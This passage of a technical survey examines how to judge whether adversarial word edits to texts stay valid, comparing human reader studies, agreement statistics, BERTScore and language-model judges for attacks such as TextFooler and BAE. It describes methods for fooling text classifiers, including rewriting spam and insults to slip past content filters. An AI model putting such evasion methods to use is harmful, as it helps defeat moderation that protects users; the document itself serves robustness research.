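The new encoder also became worse at retrieval (finding relevant texts in a collection), with its average score falling from 43.1 to 36.1. In its title, *Training for Compositional Sensitivity* reports a similar decline. A validity filter doesn't need to retrieve documents, so the smaller drop on sentence similarity tests, from 80.3 to 77.6, matters more to a benchmark builder.

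Another option is a natural language inference model, either alone or combined with an existing measure. When Chen and Eger gave an inference model 20% of the weight and BERTScore 80%, accuracy on their planted errors rose from 65% to roughly 81%, and agreement with human ratings of translations improved slightly. The inference model alone agreed with those ratings less well than BERTScore did.

Frias had less success with an inference model. The chance that it scored a faithful rewrite above a harmful edit was 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533 on the separately written set. The second set had just ten faithful rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be anywhere from useless to moderately good.

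Some ordinary encoders can separate reversals from paraphrases when both keep the same share of the words. The best two of the nine set-ups Frias tested ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But when one of them replaced the original encoder in the instruction-checking system, balanced accuracy was only 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second. There the reversals again kept more of the wording than many of the faithful rewrites. Builders should therefore test a new encoder on edits from the actual attack, including valid edits that change most of the words.

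## Testing validity with human readers

When benchmark builders ask people to check a sample of the edits, the results depend heavily on the study's design. In one study, readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's edited texts. Another study, which asked readers different questions, estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's edits are valid.

### Choosing the question

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that changing a single word can alter a text's meaning, readability and correct label. A study that measures only one of these can miss changes in the others.

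The most direct test of label preservation is to have readers do the model's task on the edited text. In reading comprehension, this means checking whether they can still find the correct answer. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) did this for 210 naturally occurring edits, such as copy-edits, that had led a model to a wrong answer. Two readers judged each edit, a third settled disagreements, and 86% of the edits were valid.

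Readers can instead compare the edited text with the original. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, by Hauser, Meng and colleagues, asks readers whether the edit preserves the meaning, as Morris and colleagues did, rather than how similar the texts are. Readers can still misunderstand this question. In a trial run, many crowdworkers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence.

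Hauser and colleagues therefore added a note explaining that both words fit into "Today was a … day" but give it different meanings. They also included test pairs with obvious answers, such as "help" and "hindrance" or "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them. Without such checks, a study could count antonyms as valid edits.

### Showing the edit alone or beside the original

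Readers who see only the edited text are in the same position as the model or an ordinary user. This works well for questions about whether the text looks natural and for questions about its label, where seeing the original could influence the answer. Readers need both versions to judge whether the meaning has changed, preferably with the changes highlighted.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), 21 readers with master's or doctoral degrees compared original and edited abstracts of scientific papers without being told which was which. They judged whether the two had the same research content, whether each was suitable as a formal abstract, and which one was the edited version. They generally found the same content in both and considered the edited versions at least as suitable as the originals. But readers may notice things when comparing two versions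 that they would miss when reading only one, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how suspicious an edited abstract looks on its own.

The amount of surrounding text matters as well. Hauser and colleagues had crowdworkers rate single word replacements from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree). For each of four attacks, they collected ratings of 100 word pairs without context and 100 in a window of 11 words:

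| Attack | Average rating without context | Average rating in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Ratings for PWWS dropped most when readers saw the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that its WordNet synonyms often match the wrong sense of the word they replace. In a study without context, readers would have rated PWWS almost as highly as TextFooler.

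### How many readers per edit

One reader per edit can be enough to estimate an attack's average validity, because many of the readers' mistakes cancel out or can be estimated from unedited texts. Choosing which edits to keep in a benchmark takes several readers per edit, because each edit has to be judged individually.

If each reader labels 88.8% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be right 96.5% of the time with three readers and 98.8% with five. The real improvement will be smaller, because an ambiguous text can mislead several readers at once.

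Readers also have habits that affect all their answers, such as being unusually strict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many ratings a reliable statistical comparison needs. When the analysis took such habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings. A validity study probably needs fewer, since people disagree less about whether a film review is positive than about whether a comment is toxic. But it should still spread the edits over many readers, so that one strict person doesn't decide the result for a whole attack.

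### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

Readers sometimes agree by chance, especially if there are only two possible answers. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It requires the same number of ratings for every edit, but the raters can be different people each time, which suits crowdsourcing.

As an example, three readers judge each of five edits:

| Edit | "Valid" | "Invalid" | Pairs of readers who agree |
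|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Altogether, 11 of the 15 pairs agree, so the observed agreement P is 0.733. Nine of the 15 answers are "valid", or 60%. If readers gave their answers at random in these proportions, two of them would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is the expected agreement Pₑ. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieved:

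$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.733 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the edits are valid. Suppose three readers judge 20 edits. They all call 18 valid, and two of the three call each of the other two valid. Pairs of readers agree 93% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is 94%, so kappa is slightly negative (−0.03). *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two raters. It compares two cases, and in both cases two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the agreements were "yes" and one was "no", but 0.77 when the agreements were split almost evenly. A report should therefore give the raw agreement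 and the share of each answer along with kappa.

Fleiss' kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 1 and 2 count as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. For such scales, the average distance from the middle rating is easier to interpret. High agreement doesn't prove the readers are right, since they may all have misunderstood the question in the same way.

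### Do readers give edited texts the right label?

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 adult readers, about half of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Most attack developers had run much smaller studies. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey of earlier work, TextFooler's developers had used two readers and BERT-Attack's three. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, and the texts, of at most 50 words each, came from three sentiment datasets: IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews.

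Each participant first saw five original and five edited texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labeled each one positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more edited texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared these four texts with the originals.

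Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the originals. They mislabeled about 11% of the originals, so the 28% of edited texts they mislabeled are not necessarily all invalid. Some of the errors on the originals must be ordinary mistakes, and others may come from reviews whose original label was doubtful.

A simple correction is possible because there are only two labels. Let v be the share of edits that preserve the label. If readers judge edited texts as accurately as originals, they give the original label to 88.78% of the valid edits and, by mistake, to 11.22% of the invalid ones:

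$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,v + 0.1122\,(1 - v) \quad \Rightarrow \quad v \approx 0.78$$

By this estimate, about 22% of the edits are invalid. The true share could be lower, because participants rated the edited texts less clear than the originals (2.60 versus 3.44 on a 1-to-4 scale) and may have made more mistakes on them.

Each attack in the table gets the same correction. FGA and IGA are variants of the genetic attack, PSO uses another kind of population search, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author.

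| Attack | Given the original label | Estimated valid after correction | Called computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 57% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 67% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 94% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
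| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 97% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 98% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All edited texts | 71.9% | 78% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

For the four attacks with more than 80% correct labels, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing. Both attacks take their candidates from masked language models, which often assign high probability to antonyms. Each attack received only about 90 to 230 label judgments, so the percentages in the first column are uncertain by roughly 5 to 7 points.

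The overall figure also depends on the mix of attacks and edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to include light and heavy edits equally, with 5% to 40% of the words changed, but the attacks may not normally produce that mix. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, which gave their texts an advantage in the questions about meaning and suspicion.

Readers' command of English made almost no difference to how accurately they labeled the edited texts. Native speakers labeled 70.7% correctly, and people with limited working proficiency labeled 72.4% correctly. A benchmark builder who needs only sentiment labels may not have to restrict the study to native speakers.

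### The effect of changing more words

Edits that changed more words looked more suspicious, were less clear and preserved less of the meaning. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and the share of correct labels. This may be because attacks that fool the model with a single replacement often change the word that expresses the opinion, while attacks that need many replacements may make milder changes.

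Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, had people annotate edits and found that smaller ones were more likely to be valid. Limiting the number of changed words may therefore help, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on such a limit to preserve labels.

The results on grammar are harder to believe. Participants apparently reported fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more errors in those texts. Participants also seemed less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors. When they saw only the edited text, BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate of the nine attacks and CLARE the highest. But when they compared the edited text with the original, BERT-Attack had added the most errors and CLARE the fewest.

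A coding mistake would explain all three oddities if it reversed the answers to the first grammar question. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that there are no errors, but the analysis may have counted "yes" as reporting an error. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead conclude that people and grammar checkers identify errors differently. Until someone checks the coding against the published data, the study is weak evidence that grammatical errors don't make a text look suspicious.

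### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues used their ratings of single replacements to estimate how many whole edits preserve the meaning. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree", and an edited text as valid only if every replacement in it was. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, then

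$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, q is about 0.24. The shares of texts in the table are invented but roughly match the study's counts. In a larger set of TextFooler's edits, 11% of the AG-News edits and 26% of the Yelp edits changed only one or two words.

| Words replaced | Share of edited texts | Chance that all replacements are valid | Valid texts, as a share of the total |
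|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 or more | 65% | At most 0.3% | At most 0.2% |

The total is about 3.4%, close to the study's estimate that 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid. The estimates were slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The conclusion that 96% to 99% of the attacks are invalid is based on these estimates.

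Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which is unlikely because some texts contain many more words with good synonyms than others. Suppose 44% of replacements are valid in half of the texts and 4% in the other half, so the average is still 24%. The chance that three replacements are all valid then rises from 1.4% to 4.3%, and the total for the table rises from about 3.4% to about 5%. In the extreme case, where the replacements in each text are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of the texts would be valid.

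Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but argue that their estimate is probably too high. Most of the attacks choose the last replacement to keep sentence similarity high, so the earlier ones are likely to be worse than average. For example, if the first of two replacements has an 8% chance of being valid and the last has a 40% chance, both are valid only 3.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each has a 24% chance. However, in a text with one replacement, that replacement is also the last. These texts account for most of the valid edits in the table, and a 40% chance would raise their contribution from 2.4% to 4%.

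Hauser and colleagues suspect that readers are also less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that edits preserve meaning less well as more words change, which supports this. The exact range of 96% to 99% is therefore not reliable, but the conclusion that most of these edits fail to preserve the meaning holds under quite different assumptions about dependence.

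That conclusion is consistent with the high share of correct labels for TextFooler, because a review can contain several inaccurate synonyms and still be clearly negative. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study rated TextFooler's edits 2.47 out of 4 on average for preserving meaning, so they also saw changes in meaning that didn't affect the label. Many of these edits could work in a sentiment benchmark, but few could in a benchmark of paraphrases.

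### How suspicious edited texts look

An edit can be valid and still look odd, so Morris and colleagues proposed showing people a shuffled mix of original and edited texts and asking which ones a computer had altered. A text passes if the share of readers who call it altered stays below a chosen limit.

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants called 60.3% of the edited texts computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. They found 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many words had changed. They suspected 87% of the edited texts with the lowest clarity rating and only 26% of those with the highest.

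Readers find it harder to spot changes in long texts. Lin and colleagues asked people with academic writing experience to pick out edited papers, then told them that a paper had been attacked and asked them to find the edited paragraph. Synonym replacements were especially hard to find, even with the warning. The larger study used 50-word reviews, so it probably overstates how noticeable attacks would be in long documents.

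Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that the text is unaltered) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Crowdworkers rated about 3,000 texts, made up of short film reviews and versions edited by four attacks:

| Text | Average suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
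| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The differences are small, and the share of texts counted as suspicious depends heavily on the cut-off used to turn ratings into a yes or a no. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, readers suspected 27% of the edited texts and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the 71% is closer to Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.3%. But the figures for the originals are far apart, at 61% and 21.4%. With either cut-off, the gap between edited and original texts is about 10 points, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39.

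The two studies also rank the attacks differently. BAE produced the most suspicious texts of the four attacks in one study, but less suspicious texts than TextFooler in the other. Tonni and colleagues can't explain the difference. Participants answered different questions in each study, and those in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study also judged grammar and clarity before deciding, which may have drawn their attention to problems in the text.

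Individual readers also disagreed a lot. Of the 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 received the same rating from all three. The average distance from the median of a text's three ratings was 0.61, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1.33 is the maximum. One person's impression is weak evidence of how suspicious a text is, so a benchmark that removes suspicious items needs several ratings of each.

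Similarity scores can't replace these ratings, because a high BERTScore is no evidence that a text looks natural. The correlation between BERTScore F1 and readers' suspicion was only −0.09, partly because the readers disagreed with each other and partly because the edited texts all scored about the same. The averages for the four attacks were between 0.984 and 0.986.

Tonni and colleagues then trained a model to predict the suspicion ratings and added it to TextFooler as a constraint, with a maximum predicted rating of 2.5. In a test on 23 texts that had looked especially suspicious, readers preferred the new version in 18 cases and the ordinary TextFooler version in five. The new texts looked more natural, but the test did not measure whether they still had the correct label.

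### When naturalness matters

Whether a benchmark should require natural text depends on what it is meant to test. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince a person, who may have learned to look for awkward language. If the edits make the email look strange, it is no longer a realistic threat, even if the request for a password is still clear. The same applies to fake reviews that have to persuade customers.

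Other attackers don't need to hide their changes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, give the example of someone trying to post an insult on a site that blocks offensive messages. Writing "foo lish" may fool the site's detector, and readers will still understand the insult. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that security research should prioritize fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries, and treat text quality as secondary. A naturalness filter would remove the edits these attackers use.

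In a test of comprehension, the edited text has to be clear enough for a reader to find the correct answer, but it doesn't have to look as if a person wrote it. "The film is restrained by its predictable conspiring" is strange English, but most readers will recognize it as criticism, so it can be a fair test of whether a model does too. A benchmark meant to represent what people normally write shouldn't include that sentence, but it might include spelling mistakes, since people often make them.

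## Testing validity with a language model

Unlike human readers, a language model can check edits during an attack's search, and researchers can give it much the same questions. Its answers are useful only if they match people's, including on the unusual edits that the search selects.

### Scores from 1 to 5

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 an original text and its edited version, with double square brackets around the changed words. The prompt asked for an analysis of at most 50 words, then a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). Asking for the reasons first lets them influence the score, and people can read them afterwards to see why an edit failed. The paper gives an example of each score:

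| Score | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | achieves its main strategic objective | perceives its cardinal political objective |
| 2 | sharp, smart satire | sharp, impertinent irony |
| 3 | far more witty than it is wise | not more funny than it is wise |
| 4 | a solid job | a solid labor |
| 5 | true star | unfeigned star |

The score replaces the embedding similarity C in the validity condition, so the filter accepts an edit if its score is at least ε. With ε = 3, the filter would accept the third edit, although that edit negates the comparison in the original.

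The prompt's wording determines which standard the judge applies. The prompt in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires each question to entail the other and both to have the same correct answer, so it covers both meaning and label. Zhou and colleagues ask only about meaning. They also identify the edited text and tell the judge to expect synonyms, which could make it more lenient. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, avoided this by showing the judges each pair in random order without identifying the edited text.

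### An audit of five attacks

Zhou and colleagues first checked the successful edits of five attacks. These included A2T, which uses the victim model's gradients to choose the words to replace, and a faster version of the genetic attack. GPT-4 and five of the paper's authors rated edits using the same instructions.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean BERTScore | Filtered by people | Filtered by GPT-4 |
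|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 0.957 | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 0.951 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 0.947 | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 0.960 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 0.953 | 28.8% | 35.3% |

BAE's success rate falls from 99.6% to 11.7% when people check whether its edits preserve meaning, although the edits have a mean BERTScore of 0.951. The paper's abstract says that attacks can generate "up to 87.9% invalid adversarial examples", but 87.9 is the drop in percentage points. The invalid share of BAE's successful edits is 87.9 / 99.6, or 88.3%. The two figures are close only because BAE nearly always succeeds. For A2T, a drop of 34.9 points means that 44% of the successful edits are invalid.

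The abstract also describes the attacks as using constraints such as BERTScore, but according to the paper's own list, none of the five uses it as a constraint by default. The audit therefore shows that invalid edits can have high BERTScores, but not how many of them a BERTScore threshold would stop.

Zhou and colleagues do not say how many edits people rated in the audit or which scores counted as valid. The raters also knew what the study was about. But the BAE result is consistent with a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which readers did little better than guessing when they labeled BAE's edits.

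### Training a smaller judge

Querying GPT-4 about every candidate would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate it. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack against BERT on 15,300 texts, and GPT-4 scored and explained the 13,797 successful edits. They then trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to produce the explanation and the score, and named the trained model AVLLM. Short film reviews make up 79% of the edits, while only 198 edits come from IMDB, so AVLLM was trained on few long texts.

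| Comparison | Same score | Within one point | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| AVLLM and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |
| AVLLM and people | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the exact matches may not be convincing and rely instead on the 99% agreement within one point. But this is weak evidence on a five-point scale, where two judges picking scores at random would agree within one point 52% of the time. If 90% of the human scores were 1, 2 or 3, a judge that always answered 2 would reach 90% even without reading the texts. The scores here probably are mostly low, since AVLLM's averages range from 1.25 to 2.67 across attacks, datasets and victim models.

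A one-point difference can also change the decision. Scores of 2 and 3 count as agreement, but if the threshold is 3, an edit fails with a 2 and passes with a 3. A benchmark builder needs the rates of false accepts and false rejects at the chosen threshold, which the paper does not report.

Zhou and colleagues also used the Mann–Whitney test and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's scores and people's. This test compares the two sets of scores as a whole, so the result would be the same if GPT-4's scores were shuffled among the edits.

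AVLLM agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does, even though it was trained on GPT-4's labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised training. That training may have averaged out some of the random variation in GPT-4's answers, which vary at the setting they used.

### Comparison with BERTScore

Zhou and colleagues then used AVLLM as a constraint in four attacks and compared it with thresholds on USE and BERTScore. They used GPT-4 to judge which successful edits were valid. The table gives averages over the four attacks on short film reviews, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

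| Constraint | Attack success rate | Filtered success rate | Valid share of successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's defaults | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% |
| USE ≥ 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% |
| BERTScore ≥ 0.90 | 42.4% | 14.7% | 35% |
| BERTScore ≥ 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% |
| AVLLM ≥ 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 37% |
| AVLLM ≥ 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% |
| AVLLM ≥ 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% |

With a minimum BERTScore of 0.95, the attacks succeed on 22.9% of the texts, and their edits are both successful and valid on 9.1% of all texts. With a minimum AVLLM score of 3, these figures are 52.3% and 37.8%. The share of successful edits that are valid is about the same with the strict USE threshold as with AVLLM, but the attacks find less than a tenth as many valid edits with USE, so AVLLM's main advantage over USE is the number of valid edits it allows. Results on SST-2 are similar, with filtered success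 rates of 42.5% for AVLLM and 9.9% for BERTScore at the same thresholds.

The BERTScore thresholds are hard to interpret. Edits made with the default constraints already averaged 0.956, so a minimum of 0.90 on the same scale should have blocked few of them, yet the success rate fell by half. The constraint and the reported averages may come from different BERTScore models or settings. A threshold of 0.95 may therefore not be equally strict in another program.

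A bigger problem is that GPT-4 both labeled AVLLM's training data and judged this comparison. If GPT-4 wrongly accepts a certain kind of change, AVLLM can learn the same error, and the attack can then exploit it without GPT-4's judgments revealing the problem. The audit is somewhat reassuring, because success rates filtered by GPT-4 were within seven points of those filtered by people for all five attacks. But the audited edits came from ordinary attacks, which didn't have to satisfy AVLLM during the search. Having people rate the edits from the AVLLM searches would be a fairer test.

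AVLLM's lead over BERTScore is large enough that it is probably real, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate analysis, the rank correlation between validity scores and BERTScore was only 0.27 overall, ranging from 0.16 on SST-2 to 0.69 on IMDB. BERTScore therefore predicted the judge's verdicts especially poorly on short texts.

### Filtering afterwards or during the search

A language model can judge the edits after the search or during it. The table compares the two approaches for attacks on BERT using short film reviews and a minimum AVLLM score of 3. The results come from separate runs, with slightly different success rates before filtering.

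| Attack | Success without the judge | Filtered afterwards | Filtered during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 71.8% | 19.6% | 52.0% |
| BAE | 96.3% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
| PWWS | 79.8% | 18.4% | 45.0% |
| TextFooler | 93.9% | 16.0% | 58.0% |

The attacks do much better when the judge screens edits during the search, because they can try another edit when one is rejected. For example, BAE changed "Nice atmosphere" to "Nice too" without the judge, but to "Great atmosphere" with it. TextFooler changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever" without the judge, and to "the noblest movie ever" with it.

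Some of the increase probably comes from edits that exploit AVLLM's errors. In the comparison with BERTScore, GPT-4 rejected 28% of the successful edits that AVLLM had scored at 3 or higher. AVLLM's scores also vary randomly, which gives a search more chances to get a bad edit accepted. On IMDB, BAE succeeded more often with a minimum score of 4 (57.5%) than with a minimum of 3 (47.9%). The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 73 reviews, so random variation could explain the difference.

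AVLLM is also slow. On short film reviews, an attack took an average of 34.1 seconds to produce a successful edit with a minimum AVLLM score of 3, compared with 8.1 seconds for a BERTScore of 0.95 and 2.9 seconds for the default constraints. At these speeds, 1,000 successful edits would take about 9.5 hours with AVLLM and 2.3 hours with BERTScore.

Dividing each time by the share of valid edits gives about 47 seconds per valid edit with AVLLM, 20 with BERTScore and 10 with the defaults, not counting the time to identify the valid ones. If original texts are plentiful, running an ordinary attack and judging the results afterwards may therefore be faster. Judging during the search makes more sense when texts are scarce, because it finds valid edits for 37.8% of them instead of 25.6%.

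Limiting the search can also save time. For TextFooler on short film reviews, 95% of the edits with a score of at least 3 needed at most 152 queries and changed at most 31% of the words.

### Why TextFooler looks both valid and invalid

The audit's result for TextFooler lies between those of the two studies of human readers described earlier, mainly because each study asked a different question:

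| Question | Study | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Is the edited review positive or negative? | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 85.9% received the original label, or an estimated 96% after correcting for ordinary mistakes |
| Does the edited text keep its meaning? | Zhou and colleagues | 18% of successful edits did |
| Does every replacement preserve the meaning? | Hauser and colleagues | An estimated 4% of edits passed |

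An edit can pass the first test and fail the others, as happens with a long film review in one of Zhou and colleagues' prompts. The edit changes "slow" to "lento", "uninteresting" to "humdrum" and "plays a shy teenager" to "dessert a shy teenager". The reviewer still says the film was disappointing, so any reader would label the review negative. But the sentence about the actor no longer makes sense, so a reader comparing the two versions could reasonably say the meaning has changed.

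If 96% of TextFooler's edits keep the label and 18% keep the meaning, about 78% keep the label but change the meaning. The studies used different texts, so this is only a rough illustration.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) also judged edits by whether they preserved the sentiment. People changed words in reviews while seeing how the classifier responded, and the study compared their edits with those of automatic attacks, including TextFooler and BAE. The human edits were no better than the best attack's at sounding natural and preserving sentiment. This is consistent with the low scores for meaning, since an edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment.

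Studies that rate whether edits preserve meaning can differ in strictness. For TextFooler's edits to short film reviews, the average rating was 3.37 out of 5 from crowdworkers in the study by Morris and colleagues, but 1.95 from AVLLM. A 3 was neutral on the crowdworkers' scale, whereas on AVLLM's it means that the edit has altered the meaning somewhat. Both averages suggest that many edits fail to preserve the meaning, but the share depends on the scale and the cut-off.

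### Judges in newer attacks

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, replaced BERTScore with a language model in an attack that rewrites whole texts. The model scores similarity from 1 to 10. They object that BERTScore makes errors on antonyms, negation, names and numbers, and that its scores don't show what an attack should fix.

One example pairs "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with a version in which the project is a complete failure and falls short. The pair has a BERTScore F1 of 0.964 and a USE cosine similarity of 0.819, but GPT-4o rates it 1 out of 10.

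Another example from Sultana and colleagues shows how this approach can become too permissive. A spam message tells the reader to call a number for an important customer service announcement. The rewrite mentions changes to a billing process and a monthly subscription, then asks the reader to call the same number. They accept the rewrite because it still serves the spammer's purpose. The edit is valid by the label standard because the message is still spam, but it adds claims that were not in the original.

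For hate speech, the attack sometimes changes the correct label for the text. One rewrite, produced under instructions to remove the offensive language while keeping the meaning, replaced an insult for a woman with "this person". If the result is no longer offensive, a classifier that calls it harmless is correct. The attack's 96.8% success rate against GPT-4o on hate speech therefore probably counts some correct classifications as successes. Sultana and colleagues note that many of the hateful and toxic texts became less aggressive, and that the judge also gave high scores to fake news items with invented scenarios.

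The threshold also depends on the judge. Llama-3-70B gave scores of 1 or 2 to texts it rated as different and 6 or more to those it rated as similar, with nothing in between, so Sultana and colleagues set its threshold at 6. They used 7 for GPT-4o. Llama also gave high scores to short fragments of the original messages, and the researchers recommend GPT-4o as the judge.

Guo and colleagues evaluated LBA, their 2026 attack, by checking the labels of the edited texts rather than their meaning. They asked GPT-4o to label the texts and asked whether it fully understood them. Ten volunteers labeled a separate sample of edited texts, which came from two of the datasets and was made with a larger query budget.

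| Dataset | Originals labeled correctly by GPT-4o | Edits given the original label by GPT-4o | Edits GPT-4o fully understood | Edits given the original label by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% | 70.4% |
| AG-News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% | – |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% | – |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% | 90.6% |

GPT-4o gave 94.7% of the Yelp edits the original label but rated only 32.4% as fully understandable. In one restaurant review, for example, LBA changed praise for "top notch" service to "top buttocks", an edit that Guo and colleagues count as a success. The review still contains enough praise to be positive, but the new phrase is nonsense.

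Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4o with volunteers on five attacks, using short film reviews and IMDB. GPT-4o's results were within about four points of the volunteers' for every attack. This supports using GPT-4o to estimate the average validity of sentiment labels, but GPT-4o and the volunteers may still have disagreed on individual texts.

### Recent judges and human labels

Klein tested judges in more detail. One test used restaurant reviews that crowdworkers had edited to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food, but not of another. Other workers then labeled the opinions in both versions. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of these workers 92% of the time on whether the edits had changed each opinion, about as often as a single worker agreed with the others. A second judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the majority 77% to 84% of the time.

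Klein accepted an edit only if both judges approved it. This rule rejected 84% of the 89 edits that failed to make the intended change, but it also rejected half of the 440 correct ones. It kept about 220 correct edits and 14 failed ones, which raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%.

After filtering, a smaller share of the remaining edits would be valid if the attack produced mostly invalid edits. If only 180 of 1,000 edits were valid, roughly the share that Zhou and colleagues found for TextFooler, the same error rates would leave 90 valid and 131 invalid edits, so 41% of the remaining edits would be valid. The real error rates could differ, because Klein's edits did not come from synonym attacks.

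Klein also planted errors in edited Amazon reviews that both judges had previously accepted, with 50 edits for each type of error. A newer Qwen model served as the second judge. The table shows how many of the edits in one set the judges still accepted:

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-120b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Reversed opinion | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Stronger or weaker opinion | 18% | 68% | 16% |
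| Garbled words | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges caught most reversed opinions, which similarity scores often miss. They were much worse at catching small factual changes, partly because the acceptance rule allows minor changes in meaning. That rule may suit sentiment analysis, but a benchmark for fact checking would need a stricter one.

The judges also disagreed about harmless edits. When Klein replaced neutral words in the restaurant reviews with synonyms, gpt-oss-120b accepted 92% of the edits and Qwen3-32B only 46%, with a kappa of 0.07. The choice of judge could therefore greatly affect how many valid edits remain with synonym attacks.

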